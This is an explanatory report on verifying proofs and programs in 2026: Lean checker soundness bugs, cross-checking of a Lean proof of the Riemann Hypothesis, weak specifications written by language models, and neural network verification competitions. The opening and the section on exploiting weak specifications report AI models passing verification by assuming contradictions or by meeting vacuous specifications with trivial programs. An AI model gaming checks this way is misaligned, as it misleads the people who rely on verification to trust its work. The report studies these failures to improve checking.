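So far, there is little sign of AI systems exploiting bugs in proof checkers unprompted. Joachim Breitner works on Lean's checkers at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he says he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to. However, AI systems have found weaknesses in other graders. In the AlgoVeri tests, for example, models passed verification by assuming a contradiction.

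### The bugs of 2026

Breitner says people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers before 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. On 22 July, the release notes from Lean (2026) reported a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug therefore made little difference, and it didn't affect people who checked proofs separately.

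The next one was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof because of a missing check on nested inductive types, which are data types such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees.

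According to Lean's notes on the repair, this bug didn't affect nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, but Kumar exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was also vulnerable. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after his report, according to their account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

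The August version of Lean fixed five confirmed soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five could also have caused comparator to accept an invalid proof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a short, nonsensical proof as correct. The bug was in a library function for extracting parts of a text string, not in the kernel's logic, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

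These failures need different repairs. Adding the missing check fixes a hole in the kernel, but if code interferes with the kernel, the proof needs to be checked in a separate process. A checker written in another programming language can catch faults in Lean's library or runtime.

Lean's developers have made such cross-checks easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a proof and runs it through the official kernel and four others inside a sandbox, which limits what the checking programs can do to the rest of the computer.

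### A checker with its own proof

One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The proof interprets Lean's statements as sets. Whenever con-leche accepts e as a proof of t, e stands for a member of the set that t stands for. A false statement stands for the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm and, provided that set theory is consistent, contradictions in the logic it implements. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

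Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. If the kernel wrongly accepted that proof, con-leche could still have bugs. A mistake in Lean's compiler or runtime could also affect it. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that Lean's compiler and Rust's share the same bug.

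### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The zeta function, ζ, takes complex numbers as input, and the points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Riemann conjectured in 1859 where those points lie. Mathlib's version says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians already understood the zeros at the negative even numbers. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

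This statement was already part of Mathlib, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. Loeffler and Stoll had described it the year before in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It was therefore much easier to check than a new formalisation would have been.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days earlier for any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour and expressed "full confidence" that it is correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed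 the statement.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Claude Code to run the checks and published the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The checks covered the hypothesis and four other theorems, one of which extends it to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ.

To make sure that the code proved the right theorems, the checkers used a reference file that contained only the five statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and imported only Mathlib. A program then compared these statements with the ones Alpöge's code proves. (PutnamBench's leaderboard has used an earlier tool of this kind, SafeVerify, for some submissions, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.)

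| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code is incomplete | Compile every file | All 175,187 compiled |
| The theorems are the wrong ones | Compare them with the reference file | All five match |
| The proof assumes too much | List the axioms behind each theorem | Only the three standard ones |
| Someone altered Mathlib | Compare its compiled files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical |
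| Lean's kernel has a bug | Run nanoda on the export | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Lean's logic is flawed | Run con-leche on the export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Another independent checker, lean4lean, also accepted every compiled file, though five needed a higher step limit. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that Sutherland tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This helps check the definitions, since a badly defined zeta function would probably have made some of those proofs fail.

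The export contains the explicit proof as data, so a checker can read it without running any of Alpöge's code. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export, so the result is unlikely to be due to tampering or a hardware fault on one machine.

Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-cutting bug that Trail of Bits found, so compilation alone would have been weaker evidence than usual. But nanoda is written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which is newer than the fix.

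The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one of its data types. The successful con-leche run used a newer version. The joint statement also lists con-ron and Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had processed the export, but in Sutherland's log the official kernel was still running on the full export on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The communities may have relied on someone else's run. In Sutherland's tests, the official kernel had already accepted all the compiled files one by one, and none of the checks that had finished by 22 November had found an error.

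According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Kumar's disproof showed that two checkers can wrongly accept the same proof, but neither of those checkers had been proved correct. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of a problem was "approximately zero". That estimate seems about right for the proof's validity.

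Repeating the checks takes a powerful computer. The export is about 62 gigabytes when unpacked, and the full procedure needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current approach won't scale to the libraries of more than a billion lines that some Lean users now propose. He wants checkers that recheck only what has changed.

### Tools that rely on a solver

Dafny has a much larger trusted base than Lean. It accepts a program when its SMT solver, usually Z3, finds no violation, and it doesn't normally produce a proof that another tool could check. Users therefore have to trust the whole solver and Dafny's translation of the program into formulas.

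Many solver bugs only cause a crash or a failed proof, but the dangerous ones make the solver miss a violation. Running a second solver on the same formulas could catch some of these, but not a mistake in the translation, because both solvers would receive the same wrong formulas. Some SMT solvers can write proofs for a separate checker, as SAT solvers do in competitions, though this wouldn't catch a translation mistake either.

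Dafny also lets a programmer assume a claim without proving it, which is useful during development. When an AI writes the program, someone has to search it for such assumptions, just as Sutherland listed the axioms in the Riemann proof.

Anyone who runs a verified program also depends on its compiler and runtime, no matter which tool checked the proof. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* described tests of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten agents had written and verified in Lean. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the agents had proved. One came from a missing specification and let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

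### A valid proof that nobody understands yet

Computer checking has changed the order in which mathematicians accept a result. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees were 99% sure after four years that the proof was correct. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took until 2014. With the Riemann Hypothesis, the formal proof came first, and checking it took about a day.

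Alpöge says he presented the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint (2026). HeadTopics reports that he admits he does not fully understand some of its methods, which lie outside his field, and that he plans to rewrite the proof in a form people can read. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already published a draft explanation.

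The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that people value proofs for the understanding they give as well as for their certainty. In an October lecture reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Terence Tao similarly argued that solving problems is a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms mathematics. People can learn methods for other problems from a proof they understand, but they get little beyond the theorem itself from 17 million lines that no person has read.

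The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, which it still listed as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

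## Who checks that the specification says what was meant?

Language models now write specifications as well as proofs, and in recent tests many specifications that passed verification were too weak. Automatic checks catch a good share of these faults, but a person still has to do the final check that the specification says what they meant.

### What a sorting specification can miss

A program that always returns an empty list meets a sorting specification that requires only ascending order. Also requiring the output to contain the same values as the input isn't enough if repeats are ignored, since the program could then turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing as often as before. For any list of whole numbers, exactly one output meets both requirements.

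Even the repaired specification ignores running time. A program could try every order until it finds an ascending one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion orders per second the search could take 77 years. Dafny could still accept the program, because it eventually stops. The specification also allows the program to fill the computer's memory or send a copy of the list to a stranger. Dafny makes programmers declare which existing data a program may change, but they would have to model time, memory use and network traffic separately.

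### Weak, contradictory, vacuous or wrong

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) classifies specifications by how many outputs they permit for each valid input (one that satisfies the precondition). The first three rows below follow its definitions. The last row describes a fault that counting outputs cannot reveal.

| Fault | Definition | Sorting example | Which programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
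| Too weak | Some valid input has several permitted outputs | The output is in ascending order | Correct ones and some wrong ones |
| Contradictory | Some valid input has no permitted output | The output is a rearrangement in which each number is larger than the last (impossible for [2, 2]) | None |
| Vacuous | No input is valid | The input has more than ten items and fewer than five | All |
| Precise about the wrong thing | Each valid input has one permitted output, but people wanted another | The output is a rearrangement in descending order | Only wrong ones |

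A specification that permits several outputs for the same input isn't always faulty. If a program sorts customers by age, its users may not care which of two 40-year-olds comes first.

The DafnyCert tool shows that a specification is weak by changing the program until it finds a version that still verifies but gives a different output for some valid input. To check that a specification permits only one output for each input, it writes a test program that calls the original twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny verifies a call using only the specification, so the proof succeeds only if the specification determines the output.

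One program in the tests calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passed verification.

Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks. In one benchmark, a language model had written a strong and a weak specification for each problem. Among the files with a single program, 70.2% of the supposedly strong specifications were weak. In the other benchmark, 19 of 218 specifications were weak although people had judged them strong.

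Experts make such mistakes in large projects too. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system that carried out each request exactly once, although its specification didn't require this. Other researchers disabled the code that filtered out repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

### Why a proof can't settle the last step

A proof connects one formal statement to another, so proving that a specification matches someone's intention would require stating the intention formally too. That statement would be a second specification, and somebody would have to check that it matches what the person meant. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, and calls validating specifications the main bottleneck.

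Parts of the comparison can still be formal. A solver can look for an input that satisfies the precondition, test whether the specification accepts a particular output, or try to prove two specifications equivalent. But a person has to supply the examples or decide what to do if the specifications differ.

### How often models get it wrong

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five language models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust programming tasks that already had reference specifications. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that the researchers could assess. They checked whether each of these specifications was nontrivial, whether it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to the reference. Only 42.3% passed all three checks.

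The true error rate is probably lower than that suggests. For about 24% of the accepted results, the checks produced a counterexample or a proof that the specification was trivial. Another 29% failed only because Verus couldn't prove they matched the reference, and some of those may be correct. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are also old now.

In one example, a program had to return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection, so a program given [1, 2] and [3] could return [9].

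For mathematics, *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models acting as judges accepted the translations of only 57.7% of the statements as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that had compiled but been rejected, and confirmed errors in 54.

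Newer models do much better on these statements. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for the translations it had written itself without tools. Two models later reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found real errors in only 4, but one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, which was partly assessing its own work. However, the judge had also given different grades to the translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, which supports the view that many of the rejections were mistakes.

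Results were much worse for temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into temporal logic formulas. Of its outputs, 93.7% were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. Since 86.2% passed checks for syntax, contradictions and triviality, at least 58% passed those checks but weren't equivalent to the reference.

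A model that reads existing code can also copy the code's mistakes. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models given both a requirement and a faulty program may be misled by the program or write a specification too weak to expose the fault. For example, if a sorting program drops repeated values, a model might write a specification that allows this.

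### Do automatic judges agree with experts?

Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both scored it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 statements translated by Aristotle. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections, so a rejection was more likely to be wrong than an acceptance.

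The reviewers also disagreed with each other, with any two agreeing on between 76% and 91% of the cases. One dispute was about whether a translation had stated a property that was implied by the type of object it used.

Other automatic judges have been much less reliable. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports a manual check of Herald, a system that translates mathematics into Lean. Only 67% of its translations were correct, far fewer than a language-model judge had estimated.

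### Do models exploit weak specifications?

Models take advantage of weak specifications when they write programs to meet them. Bursuc and colleagues found trivial solutions to some of their vericoding tasks and counted them as correct because the programs met the specifications as written. As we saw, models did something similar in the AlgoVeri tests.

The risk is greater when the same system also writes the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents write a Dafny specification, a program and a proof. In an early audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted had postconditions that never referred to the separate specification. Some of those postconditions may still have been adequate, but one program just returned 0, and its postcondition required only that the result not be negative.

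The researchers then made the system reject such components. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, though errors in the tests or in the translation into Rust could also explain some failures.

Vempaty and colleagues also ran another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all, so the 99.1% is a poor measure of whether the programs were correct. The missing postconditions aren't good evidence of cheating, because the example in the prompt had none either.

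Omissions may be more common than blatant cheating. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for Dafny, analysed 115 failures, of which 60 involved weak specifications and only 4 involved trivial ones.

### Testing a specification

One way to test a specification is to give it inputs paired with right and wrong outputs. For example, a sorting specification should accept [1, 3] as the output for [3, 1] and reject the empty list. To measure how much such tests catch, Wang and colleagues took specifications that matched their references, altered one side of each, and reran the tests.

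| Alteration | Caught |
|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | 391 of 394 |
| Precondition too loose | 46 of 62 |
| Postcondition too loose | 334 of 415 |
| Postcondition too strict | 0 of 72 |

The last figure is zero because the examples of correct outputs came from programs that also met the stricter requirement. Suppose the program that sorts customers happens to keep people of the same age in their original order. A specification that requires this would pass every test, but it would reject another program that sorts just as well.

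Passing the tests is only moderate evidence that a specification matches what was meant. Of the models' specifications that passed every available test, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

Another option is to test a specification against faulty programs, as DafnyCert does. It automatically found a suitable alternative program for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications in its data, without a reference specification. This method can also expose claims that are true but useless. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least zero. In its tests, assertions from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for holding on correct programs but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty ones.

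### Comparing two formalisations

Two people, or two runs of a model, can formalise the same requirement separately. If their postconditions are Q₁ and Q₂, a solver tries to prove both

Q₁ ⇒ Q₂ and Q₂ ⇒ Q₁.

If only the first holds, Q₁ is stricter, and any output that satisfies Q₂ but not Q₁ is a concrete case to discuss. (The preconditions need the same comparison.)

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this to five formalisations of each requirement. If they disagree about what happens at exactly 33°C or 40°C, for example, a language model rewrites the requirement to make that clear. But the comparison won't reveal a misreading that all five share, and runs of the same model may well misread a sentence in the same way.

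Proving equivalence can also be difficult. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of Lean statements that their judges had accepted as translations of the same text, and could prove only 113 pairs equivalent. If two formalisations differ, the proof attempt doesn't show which one is wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications and found probable defects in 36. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against the original turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

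### Consequences and back-translation

People may find it easier to judge a specification's consequences than its formulas. A solver could show that a sorting specification allows [3, 1, 3] to become [1, 3], which a user could recognise as wrong without knowing any logic. The tool for auditing requirements similarly takes a question about a safety scenario and either proves the claimed answer from the requirements or returns a case in which it fails. We have less evidence about how many mistakes people catch by reading such results.

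In back-translation, one language model turns the formal statement into ordinary prose, and a person or another model compares the prose with the original. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) hide the comments in the Lean code from the translating model, so that it has to describe what the code states. They combine this with a direct comparison by GPT-5.5 and two mechanical checks. One calculates both sides of an equation at sample points. The other looks for vacuous theorems, for example by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and testing whether the proof still works.

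| Data set | Wrong among accepted: all checks | Wrong among accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct ones flagged: all checks | Correct ones flagged: GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate mathematics | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method missed fewer errors but raised many more false alarms, which someone has to review. The researchers developed it while working on the special functions, so the other two rows are a fairer test.

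Back-translation alone missed an error in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The original listed the zeros by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them by their real parts. No complete list in that order exists, so the Lean version's assumptions contradicted each other. All the language-model judges accepted the translation, and only the check for vacuous theorems caught the error.

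The numerical check caught a different kind of mistake, in which the Lean translation was faithful but the original statement was false. The statement implied that |z| ≤ C|z|² for some fixed C and all z between 0 and 1, which fails when z is close enough to 0.

### Shared definitions, and words like "harm"

Mathematicians can often build on definitions that many people have already used and checked, so translators don't have to define terms such as "prime number" themselves. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, was in Mathlib before Claude helped prove it. Translators can still get the assumptions wrong, as the Fresnel example shows.

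Metz similarly contrasts mathematics, whose rules have been established for centuries, with software, which is much messier. Programmers can share specifications for sorting or for a standard file format. But the rules for a hospital's booking system may exist only in that hospital, partly as unwritten habits, so few outsiders can spot a missing rule.

The word "harm" has no agreed formal definition. A programmer could define it as an injury that needs hospital treatment. That is precise enough for a proof, but it leaves out lost savings, damaged reputations and injuries that people treat at home. Given a broader definition as well, a solver could find cases on which the two disagree, such as a broken finger treated at home. People would still have to decide whether those cases count as harm.

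## Can a neural network itself be verified?

A neural network can be verified if it is fairly small and the property covers a limited set of inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 94% of the main-track tasks, with either a proof or a counterexample. For large language models, researchers can so far prove bounds on short responses to particular prompts. Proofs that cover every possible input exist only for tiny models.

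### The usual question

A verification task consists of a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a property of the output. The question is whether f(x) has the property for every x in X.

With images, the region usually surrounds one picture. If a network labels a photo "stop sign", the region might contain every picture in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The property, called local robustness, is that the network labels all of these pictures "stop sign". It doesn't cover other photos of stop signs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls such statements "properties" rather than "specifications".

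Most of the networks in this section use ReLU neurons. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and then outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Exact solving, and why it can be slow

A ReLU neuron is either on (its output equals its input) or off (its output is 0). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard and efficient method, can check whether any input in the region breaks the property. But n neurons have 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 neurons and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

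Reluplex, an SMT solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids trying most of these. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the link between each neuron's z and its output. It then repairs neurons whose z and output don't match, and splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs keep failing.

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. One half of the proof turns any SAT formula into a network. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. For the clause (a or not b or c), add the neuron

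ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let the first output of the network be 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To rule out fractions, let the second output be the sum of ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1/2) over all variables x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula can then be satisfied exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve SAT quickly.

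The other half is easier. If someone reveals which neurons are on for a counterexample, a linear program can quickly confirm that it exists.

As with SAT, this limit applies to the worst case. The competition included 100 networks built in much this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### Bounds, and splitting when they are too loose

A verifier can also calculate a range that is sure to contain every possible output. Take the network

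y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1,

and suppose that we want to prove y < 2.5.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak. The sums can't both be 2 at once, since the first reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't record that both depend on x₂.

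A linear relaxation keeps that information. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls to 3. That still isn't enough, so the verifier splits the region by the sign of x₁ + x₂.

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0. The relaxation of the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which settles this part.
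- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂, but the bound is still 3. The verifier splits again. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

So y is at most 2 everywhere, and it reaches 2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The proof needed three regions instead of all four combinations of signs. This method is called branch and bound, and on large networks its success depends mostly on how many splits the bounds make unnecessary.

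The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way and runs on graphics chips. The Greek letters stand for numbers it adjusts to tighten the bounds. A lower bound for ReLU can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and the program searches for the best α by gradient ascent. It adjusts the β values to make use of the conditions that come from splitting, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Every permitted choice of these values gives a true bound, though a bad choice gives a looser one.

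Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre plus a list of directions in which a point can move by a limited amount. In the example, the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fills a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). A zonotope represents this diamond exactly, while the intervals also include the impossible point (2, 2).

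### The 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks. The organisers ran every tool on hardware of equal cost, and a wrong answer cancelled the points from 15 right ones.

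α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Recognises road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
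| ViT | Labels images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet | Labels images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | Labels images | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(Parameters are the numbers that training sets.)

Verification tools have made real progress on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Some of its tasks originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per task.

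But a high solve rate doesn't mean the networks are safe, because counterexamples also count as solved tasks. On the traffic signs, the winner's only results were counterexamples. The size of VGG-16 is also a poor guide to how large a network people can verify, because some of its 18 tasks let only a single pixel change.

Networks are easier to verify if their developers train them for it, but this often makes them less accurate. The competition included a set of image classifiers trained this way. One, trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. The winner still left 22 of the 60 tasks from these classifiers unsettled, although the organisers had deliberately included many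 hard ones.

### How far to trust the verifiers

Most of these tools answer "holds" when they find no counterexample, without giving a proof that a separate program could check. The organisers accept that answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a wrong "holds" can go unnoticed.

On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 tasks, while the winner managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the remaining images may not expose unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but on another benchmark it was penalised on seven of the eight tasks that had known counterexamples.

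Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, including the winner, which received one. The published counts combine false claims with missing or invalid counterexamples, so we can't tell how many proofs were wrong. One tool, Agate, received 955 penalties, at least partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

Rounding causes another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 therefore earned full points but didn't count as disproving another tool's proof. On a benchmark about cruise control, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples for the 50 tasks, while two other tools each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one task must have received contradictory answers. No tool lost points,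 probably because of the tolerance rule.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks and received no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code. Users don't need to trust an AI-written SAT solver if a checker confirms its answers, but nobody can yet check Vibecheck's "holds" verdicts that way. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs from every tool is a longer-term goal.

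### Certificates for controllers

A controller acts again and again, and each action affects its next input. Robustness around one input says little about what happens after a thousand steps. Engineers can instead look for a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state with three properties:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is the next state.

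If B starts at or below zero, it then stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the terms of the first section, "B ≤ 0" is an invariant.

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step, where v is a whole number. The controller brakes, lowering v by 1 after every step until the car stops. The car starts at d = 10 with v at most 4, and d < 0 is unsafe. The obvious candidate, B = −d, meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because a car at d = 1 with v = 3 moves to d = −2 in the next step.

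The certificate has to include the braking distance, v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2. Let

B = v(v + 1)/2 − d.

At the start, B is at most 10 − 10 = 0. If d is negative, B is positive. And while the car is moving, one step changes B to

(v − 1)v/2 − (d − v) = v(v + 1)/2 − d,

which is the same number. B also stays the same once the car has stopped, so it can never cross zero.

For a neural controller, people usually can't write down such a formula, so they train a second network to serve as B. Training samples many states and reduces the sum of

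- max(0, B(s)) for starting states,
- max(0, ε − B(s)) for unsafe states, where ε is a small positive margin,
- max(0, B(s′)) for states with B(s) ≤ 0.

A sum of zero shows only that B works on the samples. To check the other states, engineers can combine the controller, B and a model of the system's motion into one large network. A verifier then searches the whole permitted range of states for one that breaks a condition, such as a state where B(s) ≤ 0 but B(s′) > 0. Any state it finds can go into the training data for another round, as with the ranking functions for hardware.

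The competition's cersyve benchmark contains 12 such combined networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six numbers describing the state. The best tools proved six certificates correct and refuted the other six. The benchmark includes certificates from before and after a final round of training, so the faulty ones may be mostly early versions.

A Lyapunov function is a related certificate for stability. It is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, so the system keeps getting closer to the target in that measure. Another benchmark has 80 tasks that involve proving this kind of stability for a drone that moves in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool settled more than nine. But the benchmark's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network that approximates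 them, so the proofs apply only to that approximation. The next section covers how to include the environment in a guarantee.

### The distance to large language models

Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and almost a million times as many as the transformers in the ViT benchmark.

The AI provers from earlier sections can't easily close that gap. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the assistant. Neural networks also have "no semantically meaningful subcomponents" to state lemmas about (Topos Institute slides, 2025), whereas a proof about ordinary software can use lemmas about the software's separate functions.

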